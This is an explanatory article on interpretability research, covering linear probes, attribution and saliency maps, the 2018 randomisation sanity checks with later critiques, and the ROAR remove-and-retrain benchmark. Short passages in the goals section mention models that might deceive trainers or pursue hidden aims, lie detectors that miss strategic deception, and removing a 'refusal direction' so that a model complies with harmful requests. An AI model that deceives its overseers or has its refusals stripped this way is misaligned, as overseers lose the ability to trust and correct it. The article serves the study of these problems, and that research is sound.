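# Attribution maps and sparse autoencoder metrics as stand-ins for understanding a neural network

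## What interpretability was meant to provide

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Much of the work concerns neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, because nobody writes the rules they follow. Engineers choose a design and training data, an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody can say quite why the result works.

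Nobody can measure understanding directly, so researchers have measured other things in its place. Two widely studied substitutes are the attribution map, which scores how much each part of an input mattered to the output, and the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rebuilds a model's internal numbers from a few active units. Researchers have judged sparse autoencoders mainly by numerical scores. People disagree about whether good results on such measures bring understanding any closer, and much of the disagreement depends on what they wanted the understanding for.

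### Layers, activations and directions

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, applies a simple fixed function and passes the new list to the next layer. For an image classifier, the first list holds pixel brightnesses. For a language model, it is a numerical code for each token (a word or part of a word). The list that a layer produces for a given input or token is its activation. A list of *n* numbers specifies a point in *n*-dimensional space, so researchers treat activations as vectors and describe them geometrically. In a large language model, these vectors have thousands of entries.

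A single entry rarely means much by itself. Dario Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when his company, Anthropic, looked at individual units in language models, most responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. A common working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space, meaning a particular weighted combination of all the entries. If a toy activation is (0.2, 1.5, −0.7) and the direction is (0, 2, −1), multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 0 + 3.0 + 0.7 = 3.7, which measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers call a concept a feature when they take the model itself to represent it.

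The assumption can be tested. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the example of refusal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). If a language model's refusals of harmful requests depend on one direction in its activations, then deleting that direction should make the model comply.

### Probes and baselines

The simplest tool for finding a direction is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced as a kind of thermometer. The researcher freezes the network, collects activations from one layer for many labelled inputs, and trains a very simple classifier on them. For a yes-or-no concept it computes

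p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights with one for each entry of h, b is an offset, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training finds the w and b that best fit the labels, and w is then a direction for the concept. The network itself never changes.

Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. A probe on the raw pixels had an error rate of 99%. The error was 94% after the network's first block of layers and 31% after the last, falling at almost every step between. Later layers can hold no more information about the photograph than earlier ones, but they hold it in a more usable form, which is what a linear probe measures. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion. A printout of the image file as raw code contains more information than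 the picture, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

A successful probe shows that a concept can be read at a given layer, but not that the network uses it. A probe also cannot find something nobody thought to look for, because the labels are chosen first. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding software vulnerabilities with language models, describes probing datasets as built around characteristics that researchers define in advance, such as the number of lines of code.

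Alain and Bengio also put probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits before it was trained, when its weights were random. The probes' error still fell from 8% at the input to 2% a few layers in. Someone who saw only the 2% might conclude that the network had learned about digits, though it had learned nothing. Avoiding this mistake requires a baseline, a simpler or random method that a new method must beat before its results count as evidence. Baselines come up throughout the arguments over interpretability, and in several of them the two sides disagree about which baseline to use.

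### Tests that can expose a false cue

Researchers normally hold out part of their data for testing. This catches a classifier that has memorised accidental features of its training examples, since those features don't recur in the held-out data, but it cannot catch a misleading cue that runs through the whole dataset. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind (2025) divide what a probe can pick up into noise, which fails on any new data; spurious correlations, which hold throughout one dataset but fail outside it; and true signal, which holds both within the dataset and outside it.

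When they built a detector for harmful requests to a chatbot, their harmless examples included questions, but their harmful ones were all instructions. A classifier could therefore score well, even on held-out data, by treating a question mark as a sign that a request was harmless. It would then miss any harmful request phrased as a question. Only out-of-distribution testing, which uses data that differ in kind from the training data, exposes such a cue without someone having to spot it by eye.

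Detecting harmful requests is also an example of what Smith and colleagues call a downstream task, meaning a job that can be described without mentioning interpretability. Such tasks are attractive because outsiders can check the results. People may disagree about whether a method has revealed something about a model, but they can test whether a detector catches harmful requests. Smith and colleagues say these results are harder to interpret than they expected, because a single success or failure may only reflect how well the task happened to suit the method. They still regard downstream tasks as among the better evidence available.

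### The goals behind the word

By 2016 researchers were using "interpretability" for several different goals. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noticed that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition or the term was ill-defined, and his reading of the literature pointed to the latter. Researchers wanted trust in a model's predictions, clues about cause and effect, models that keep working when circumstances change, useful information for human decision-makers, and assurance that decisions were fair.

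On Lipton's account, these wishes all involve a gap between a model's score on test data and what matters once people use it. His best example is a model for predicting death from pneumonia, which rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk. This was correct in the records, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care, and the prediction would have stopped being true. Accuracy on the old records could not reveal the problem, but someone who could see how the model used asthma in its predictions might have caught it.

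Lipton distinguishes several meanings of trust. If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, accuracy figures supply it and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease with the model, even an incorrect explanation can supply it. If it means confidence that the model will serve people's real aims where these differ from the training objective, the explanation has to accurately describe the model. Lipton warned that tuning explanations to satisfy subjective demands may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are plausible but misleading. *Trust in AI* (2022) collects many claims that interpretability is crucial to trust, including Google's own guidance, and argues against them that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

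Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need an explanation of a system when they cannot fully specify what they want from it. An engineer cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a lender cannot turn fairness into a complete formula. An explanation lets them look for problems that the specification missed. Sorting mail by postal code does not require one, because mistakes do little harm and long use has tested the method. Much of the everyday demand for interpretability fits this account, such as working out why a model made a strange mistake or finding that it relies on a superficial cue like a question mark.

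Researchers concerned with the safety of advanced AI hoped for more from interpretability. They worry that a system might learn to deceive its trainers or pursue hidden aims, which would make its answers poor evidence. Amodei compares questioning such a model to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He wants something like a "brain scan" that would show tendencies to lie or seek power, and weaknesses that malicious users could exploit. He set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay he conceded that a gap remained between theory and practical value.

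Like the researchers Lipton discussed, safety researchers did not agree on a single purpose for interpretability. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda (2022) listed 19 arguments he had heard for why the work would reduce the danger from AI, including auditing a finished model before release, giving regulators something to check, and learning new science by studying what models have worked out. A small discussion group that rated the list put speeding up other safety research first. Among the highly rated reasons, the group disagreed most about auditing fully trained models. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argued against a view he said he had once held, that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards.

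These goals set very different standards. An engineer hunting for a bug can put up with a tool that gives several false leads for each good one, because checking a lead takes little effort. A deception detector that misses the one deceptive model has failed. Smith and colleagues suggest that a decent approximation of what a model is doing, without a complete inventory of its concepts, may be enough for debugging and perhaps for catching deception too. A method can be good for one purpose and useless for another, so a claim that it "improves interpretability" leaves open which purpose it is meant to serve.

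### Three ways of checking an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that evaluation in interpretability research rested on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted other evaluation methods by how close each comes to actual use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users on the real task. If the explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose patients with and without it, and the researcher counts the errors. An important baseline is how much an explanation written by another person helps.

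Human-grounded evaluation has people do simplified tasks, so members of the public can replace scarce experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. They might instead receive an explanation and an input, then predict the model's output or say what change to the input would alter it. Prediction is more demanding than choosing, since a person can prefer an explanation that teaches them nothing about the model.

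Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. The researcher picks a formal property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as how few elements it contains, and computes it. This is by far the cheapest kind of evaluation, because experiments with people take time and money and usually need approval from an ethics board, which a machine-learning group may not be able to manage. A computer can score thousands of explanations overnight and rank every new method against the old ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that once the formula is fixed, the remaining challenge is optimisation, which machine-learning researchers know how to do.

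They accepted formal scores, which they thought most appropriate where experiments with people had already validated the kind of model or property in question, but also allowed for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. They also asked that the evaluation match the claim, so a paper that promised to help with a particular application should test its method in that application or something close to it. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that researchers in natural language processing rarely carry out this kind of application-grounded evaluation, because it is slow and specific to one use.

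### Goals and their stand-ins

Operationalisation means choosing something measurable to represent a goal that nobody can measure directly, and the resulting score is a proxy metric. Lipton discusses the example of credit ratings. A lender can't observe in advance whether a person will repay a loan, so the lender uses a score built from things like debt ratio and late payments. But a borrower can raise the score by asking for higher credit limits and spending the same amount, which improves the debt ratio without making the borrower any better able to repay.

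The rating was informative until people had a reason to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it. The Google DeepMind team gives another example from AI safety. A lie detector that recognises only cases in which the model openly states that it is about to lie could score perfectly on a test made of such cases and still miss all strategic deception.

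Safety researchers need proxies because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet. Even a downstream task, such as catching harmful requests to a current chatbot, is a proxy for something people hope to do with later, more capable models. It can mislead too, though it is closer to the goal than a formula is. For any measure of understanding, it is useful to ask what the goal was, what researchers measured instead, and what happened when somebody compared the two. A score that improves from one method to the next while task performance stays the same is probably a poor proxy, but if both improve together, that counts in the score's favour unless a baseline does just as well.

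## Attribution maps and the randomisation tests of 2018

When the input is a photograph, researchers usually display an attribution map as a heat map over the picture and call it a saliency map. Computing one is difficult because, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a method has to divide a single prediction among all the inputs, and there are infinitely many ways to do this. The result can't be checked against the correct division, because nobody has it.

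Researchers therefore narrow the choice by requiring properties that a good map should have. One is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a neutral reference input. Wang and colleagues warn that a map can have such properties and still be useless.

### How the main methods compute a map

The most direct method uses the gradient. Suppose a classifier gives an image x a score S for the class "bird". For each pixel, the gradient

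E(x) = ∂S/∂x

is the rate at which S changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter and everything else stays the same. One backward pass through the network, from the output to the input, yields this rate for every pixel at once.

A function of one variable is enough to show the weakness of this method. Many networks apply a function called ReLU between layers, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take

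f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, even though x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The gradient correctly gives the effect of a small change in x, but it doesn't measure how much x contributed to the output.

A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, this gives each input's exact term in the sum. It doesn't help with f, since 2 × 0 is 0.

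Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path instead of taking it at one point. The researcher picks a baseline x′, an input meant to represent the absence of any content (for images, usually a black picture), and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The score of pixel i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For f, with baseline 0 and x = 2, the point at fraction α along the path is 2α. The gradient there is 1 while 2α is below 1, which covers half the path, and 0 for the rest. The integral is therefore ½. Multiplying by the distance travelled, 2 − 0, gives a score of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0), as completeness requires.

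The score depends on the baseline. A baseline of 1 would give x a score of 0, because f has already reached its maximum there. Any pixel with the same value in the input and the baseline also gets a score of 0, whatever the network, because the factor in front of the integral is 0.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. An ordinary backward pass sends a number back through a ReLU if the ReLU's input was positive, and sends 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation also replaces every negative number with 0. If 3, −2 and 1 arrive at three ReLUs and only the third was inactive, an ordinary pass sends on 3, −2 and 0, while guided backpropagation sends on 3, 0 and 0. The maps are clean and sharp, but as Wang and colleagues note, they cannot show anything that counted against the class. The method returns 0 everywhere on f, because f subtracts its ReLU. The number arriving at that ReLU is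 therefore −1, and guided backpropagation replaces it with 0 even at x = 0.5, where the true gradient is 1.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters over the picture, each filter producing a grid of numbers called a channel. Grad-CAM takes the channels A^k of the last convolutional layer and gives each one a weight equal to the average gradient over its grid,

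α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij,

where Z is the number of grid positions. The map is ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k), the weighted sum of the channels with negative values set to 0. Because the grid is small, the result is a soft patch over part of the picture. Researchers who want finer detail multiply it by the guided backpropagation map and call the product Guided Grad-CAM. Another add-on, SmoothGrad, reduces speckle by averaging the maps of many copies of the input with random noise added.

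### Judging maps by eye

Researchers had no correct answers to check maps against, so they largely judged them by how they looked. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, remarked that visual appeal had often guided the design of new methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that guided backpropagation produces better-looking maps than plain gradients do, but that there is no clear sense in which those maps are better.

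Judging an attribution map by eye is unreliable because the viewer already knows what the photograph shows. A map that traces the outline of a bird seems to explain why a network classified the photograph as a bird, even though the outline is in the photograph whether or not the network uses it.

Adebayo and colleagues compared an image classifier's saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture and uses no model or training data. The two looked strikingly similar, and the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled the edge detector's output most. Someone could easily have found that output convincing as an explanation, since the highlighted edges often fell on the object that gave the picture its label.

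### Destroying what the network has learned

The randomisation tests of 2018 included comparing a network's attribution maps before and after scrambling its weights. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a map that explains what it has learned should change when the weights are scrambled.

In the main experiment, Adebayo and colleagues took Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages. They started with the top layer, the one nearest the output, and worked down block by block until no learned weights remained, recomputing the maps at each stage. They called this cascading randomisation and repeated it on smaller networks trained to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and items of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others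 intact, to find out which layers each method depended on.

A separate test shuffled the labels among the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2. The researchers trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right, which it could only do by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If one network were trained on CT scans with random diagnoses and another on the same scans with the real diagnoses, and an explanation method gave the same maps for both, those maps could not be explaining the link between scan and diagnosis.

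Since looking at maps was the practice under suspicion, the comparison also needed numbers. Adebayo and colleagues used several:

- Rank correlation orders the pixels by score and measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orderings down to 0 for no relation and −1 for reversed ones. They computed it both with the signs of the scores and with the signs dropped.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch, using the average, the spread and the shared pattern of the values in each patch.
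- Histograms of gradients summarise which way the edges run in each small region, and the researchers correlated the summaries of the two maps. "Gradient" here means a change of brightness across a picture, and has nothing to do with the model.

They checked that two maps of pure random noise scored close to 0 on these measures.

### Which maps changed

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same however much of the network they randomised, on every network and dataset they tried. Randomising single layers gave the same result. For one input, an X-ray of a child's hand from a competition to estimate age from bone images, the guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and from one with entirely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

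Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of the bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks, and SSIM, the histogram measure and the rank correlation without signs all stayed fairly high. But the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, because many pixels that had counted for the class now counted against it, and the other way round.

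Shuffling the labels produced a similar pattern. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more broken up. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit, so a casual viewer would find them plausible. Integrated gradients maps changed mainly in sign, and the shape of the digit was still clearly visible.

When an attribution method multiplies by the input, the input is an obvious source of the recognisable outline the method gives for a network with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random vectors and found that the image's structure dominated the result, especially when most of the image was black. In a linear model with random weights, the plain gradient map is white noise, but integrated gradients with a black baseline gives a noisy copy of the image.

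Convolution is another source. They worked this out for the smallest possible case, a network that slides one 3×3 filter w over a grey image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient for pixel (i, j) is then

Σ_kl a_(i+k, j+l) w_kl,

where k and l run over the nine positions around the pixel and a is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't. In a uniform region the nine positions all switch on or off together, so neighbouring pixels get the same value. At an edge some are on and some are off, and the value differs. Edges therefore show up in the map for almost any filter, including a random one. Adebayo and colleagues suggested only tentatively that something similar happens in deep networks.

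### What a failed test rules out

If a method gives the same map for a trained network and a random one, nobody can use the map to tell the two networks apart. The faults a network picks up in training are in its weights, so a map that stays the same whatever the weights cannot reveal them, however sensible it looks. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Debugging that classifier requires a map that differs between a network that relies on snow and one that does not.

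The conclusion holds only for tasks that depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues allowed that a map independent of the weights might still carry some information about the network's design, since even untrained networks transform their inputs in useful ways. Alain and Bengio had already found such useful transformations when they probed an untrained digit network.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A procedure that turned the weights into random speckle would pass, because its map would change whenever the weights did. Adebayo and colleagues described the tests as "sanity checks" to run before using a method, and hoped the paper would lead to better evaluation rather than serve as a verdict on existing methods. Nearly all their critics accept that an explanation must depend on the model it explains, but they dispute whether the experiments show that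 particular methods lack this dependence, and whether the amount a map changes means anything.

### Signs and black pixels

The earliest reply came from Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients. In *A Note About*, they responded to a preliminary workshop version of the study, which had claimed that integrated gradients was insensitive to the weights. They traced the high correlations on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

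The black background of the images was one reason the rank correlations stayed high after randomisation. About 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of 0 for any network. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation when the other scores are all positive. Sundararajan and Taly simulated this with two lists of random positive numbers and found that the correlation exceeded 0.8 if half the entries were zero in the same places. When they counted only the pixels that were not black, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer. It went no lower because integrated gradients multiplies by the input. Multiplying a digit by two unrelated random vectors gives two maps with a correlation of 0.424.

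The other choice was to drop the signs of the scores. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included. The sum of all the scores also shrank towards 0 as the network lost its ability to recognise the digit, but scaling the picture to a fixed range of brightness hides this shrinkage.

The full study reported the correlation for both signed scores and absolute values, so the two sides agree on the numbers. Adebayo and colleagues based their argument on what a viewer sees, and Sundararajan and Taly conceded that people look at pictures, not numbers, and that careless displays lose information. This problem matters for someone who looks at a heat map of absolute values, but much less for someone who feeds signed scores into a program. Sundararajan and Taly also said plainly that they had not shown integrated gradients to be trustworthy.

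The input multiplier mattered mostly for images. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the cascade on integrated gradients with and without the multiplication. On an image network, removing it roughly halved the SSIM between the original maps and those of the randomised network. On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the maps changed greatly either way. A word enters such a model as a long list of numbers with no visual pattern, and the method sums the positive and negative scores along the list into one score per word, which largely cancels the multiplier's effect. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommended that users compare their maps with and without the multiplier.

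### Whether the pictures decide the result

Yona and Greenfeld argued that the choice of images could produce the same result even if the method has no fault. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight it. An untrained network may also respond most strongly to the digit, and a correct map of that network should then highlight it too. The two maps could therefore be similar and both correct. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, might have the same effect.

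They designed tasks in which the correct maps for a trained and an untrained network had to differ. For one, they cut the bottom half off a random half of the digits and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete. For another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. They also placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always labelled the pair by the object from one of two groups.

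On these tasks, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In the espresso example, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both photographs. The plain gradient behaved the same way. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gave no reason to prefer one method to the other.

This refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, since one clear case of dependence is enough. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists mainly of example maps judged by eye, though, and it does not overturn the original finding on ordinary photographs. Guided backpropagation still produces nearly the same map for a trained bird classifier as for a random network, so the map alone cannot show whether it is right or the method is unresponsive to the model. They said that they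 did not dispute the basic idea of the test, but they thought it too weak a condition to separate the many available methods.

The results of the tests also depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the tests on programs that both locate and name the objects in a picture. They scored the change in the maps by eye, using criteria such as whether the randomised network's map still traced edges. With the detector EfficientDet-D0, all four methods they tried got the same high score of 7. With an older detector, Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored 1 and integrated gradients 5. Part of the difference arises because EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, where guided backpropagation would delete negative numbers, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. The sample was only 15 images and the scoring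 was subjective, but this explanation follows from the definition of guided backpropagation.

### Why noise scores best

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more technical objection to using the tests to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* began from a conflict between two kinds of evaluation. Guided backpropagation does badly when researchers randomise the weights. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that a map rated most important and measured how far the prediction fell, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network by fixed rules. Several of the researchers had invented LRP and so had an interest in the outcome, though anyone can check their arguments.

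One argument concerns the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each map varies within a patch, σ_AB measures how far the two vary together, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is 0 and the factor nearly vanishes. A low SSIM is what counts as passing, so noise gets an almost perfect result. The check that Adebayo and colleagues ran on their measures, in which random maps scored close to 0, shows the same thing from the other side. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which helps to explain why gradient maps did so well.

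The researchers also argue that randomising a network from the top down leaves much of its behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of water, no layer above them can, whatever its weights, so a faithful map must leave the water blank both before and after randomisation. ResNets are networks with "skip connections" that copy activations past a layer unchanged, so randomising one layer often barely alters the output. Binder and colleagues showed this for ResNet-34, where a faithful map should also stay nearly the same.

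Strong activations also tend to stay influential when the layers above them have random weights. Binder and colleagues proved a bound on the chance that a group of weak activations, passed through random weights, will outweigh a group of strong ones. For groups of equal size, with every strong activation at least ten times as large as any weak one, the bound is about 3%. A strongly activated region in the last intact layer will therefore usually be bright in the map.

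Together, these arguments mean that beyond a certain point a method can only score better by becoming less faithful, for instance by adding noise. Binder and colleagues accepted that changing the weights should change the explanation. But they concluded that researchers should use the test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to compare methods that pass. They acknowledged that tests which blur parts of an image also have faults, because the altered images look unlike anything in the training data.

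### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to build versions without these faults. In Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), the researcher averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, and randomises the network from the bottom layer upwards. The averaging removes much of the speckle. Gradient methods then did noticeably worse, while guided backpropagation's score hardly changed, as one would expect if noise had made the gradient methods look better than they were. The overall spread narrowed only modestly, with the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods falling from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

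Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measures altogether. It compares the complexity of a map before and after the researcher has randomised the whole network:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e is the original map, ê is the map from the random network and ξ is the entropy of the scores. Entropy is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values and low when most pixels have about the same value. A positive q means that the map became more disordered once the network had lost what it had learned. On this measure guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method came out on top across all the networks and datasets. Randomly generated maps, which ought to come last, sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP, though by small margins.

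To test whether the new versions were more reliable, Hedström and colleagues applied small disturbances that should leave a good test's results unchanged and large ones that should change them. Each new version beat the original in 12 of 16 settings, but all the scores fell between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. Efficient MPRT also makes the debatable assumption that a faithful map becomes more disordered when the network becomes random. A method would do well on Efficient MPRT if it produced a tidy blob in the wrong place for a trained network and scattered scores for a random one.

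Hedström and colleagues also reported that every method they tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree when they randomised the weights, so all of them pass the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues had recommended keeping. That test is defensible, but on this evidence it no longer excludes any of the popular methods. The ranked versions separate the methods but put them in different orders.

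### How researchers use the test now

The randomisation test has become a standard part of evaluating explanation methods. *Quantus*, a free software library, includes the original and both repaired versions. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation measures, lists the test as a measure of fidelity, meaning how well an explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

Some researchers use the randomisation tests as their inventors intended. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) reported that its new method passed both the cascading test and the test with one layer randomised at a time. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reported rank correlations between another new method's maps before and after the weights were shuffled from the top, from the bottom and in single layers. Most were close to 0, and the researchers considered the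 result a success. But when they shuffled only the fourth layer, the correlation was 0.92, so the map barely changed. The work of Binder and colleagues suggests that the map may not be at fault, because the network's behaviour may have barely changed either, but a correlation between maps cannot show whether it did.

Other papers use the test to score explanation methods. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, averages the correlation over all the layers and uses the result to help rank methods, a use that Binder and colleagues had warned against. More recent work has tended to adopt the efficient version. *REPEAT* (2024) applied it to estimates of how uncertain an explanation is, which it was not designed for, partly because the original test takes more computation. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) included it among the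 measures for classifiers of satellite and aerial images, alongside a test that compares the maps for two different classes.

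## Attribution maps tested on removed pixels, planted faults and human users

Scrambling a network's weights can show whether an attribution map depends on the network, but not whether the network relied on the highlighted pixels. To test that, researchers have removed those pixels and measured the damage, planted faults in networks and checked whether the maps revealed them, and given maps to people who had to decide whether to trust a model.

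### Deleting the highest-ranked pixels

If a map ranks the pixels correctly, deleting the top ones should hurt the prediction more than deleting others. To compute a removal score, the researcher sorts an image's pixels by their scores in the map, replaces them in that order with a neutral value such as the dataset's average colour, and records the network's output as the damage grows. An early version of the score is the area over the perturbation curve,

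AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × ⟨Σ_k [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]⟩,

where x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k deletions, f is the probability the network gives to its predicted class, k runs from 1 to L, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all images. Suppose two deletions take the probability from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.3. The drops are 0.3 and 0.6, so the score is 0.9/3 = 0.3. A worse map, whose first two pixels lower the probability only to 0.85 and 0.8, scores 0.15/3 = 0.05.

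The score requires neither a correct map nor human participants, so it is a functionally grounded evaluation in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense. Its weakness is that deletion produces images unlike any in the training data. The prediction might collapse because the photograph is covered in grey dots, whatever the dots cover. Wang and colleagues consider it hard to tell how much of a drop comes from losing important pixels and how much from the noise that deletion adds.

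In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) deleted a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet test photograph. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

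### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues built this correction into a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a map for each image in a dataset, replaced the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels it ranked highest with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. They then measured the network's accuracy on test images altered in the same way and averaged the results of five runs. The further accuracy falls, the better the map is at finding pixels that carry information about the label.

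They used a small artificial dataset to show why retraining is needed. Each example had 16 numbers, only 4 of which carried information about the label. They ranked the numbers in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell fairly quickly as they deleted useless numbers, which made the wrong ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had deleted all 12 useless numbers.

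The main experiments used ResNet-50 on ImageNet (about 1.3 million training photographs), Birdsnap (47,386 photographs of birds) and Food 101 (75,750 photographs of dishes). Hooker and colleagues reported results for 12 methods. Three were basic maps, namely the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The other nine combined one of these maps across 15 noisy copies of the image by averaging the scores (SmoothGrad), averaging their squares (SmoothGrad-Squared) or taking their variance (VarGrad). For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also deleted pixels according to a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

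The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent, after 90% of the pixels were deleted and the model was retrained. A lower accuracy is better for the method.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
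| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad of the gradient | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

At this level, six of the 12 methods beat the random ranking on every dataset, and all six used SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. The three basic maps and their SmoothGrad versions did worse than the random ranking on every dataset. Plain gradients had passed the randomisation test, yet here they did worse than an edge detector. In Hooker and colleagues' figures, guided backpropagation narrowly beat the random ranking when they deleted only 10% of the pixels, although they describe the basic maps as consistently worse than random at every level of deletion.

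Part of the difference came from the signs of the scores. Squaring a basic map's scores without any pooling removes the signs and ranks pixels by magnitude, which moved all three basic maps slightly ahead of the random ranking. In the dispute over the randomisation tests, by contrast, integrated gradients had looked more responsive to the model when researchers kept the signs. Squaring alone explains only a small part of the gain from SmoothGrad-Squared, and Hooker and colleagues left the rest to future work. They noticed that the successful methods tended to delete whole objects, while the others deleted pixels scattered more widely over the picture.

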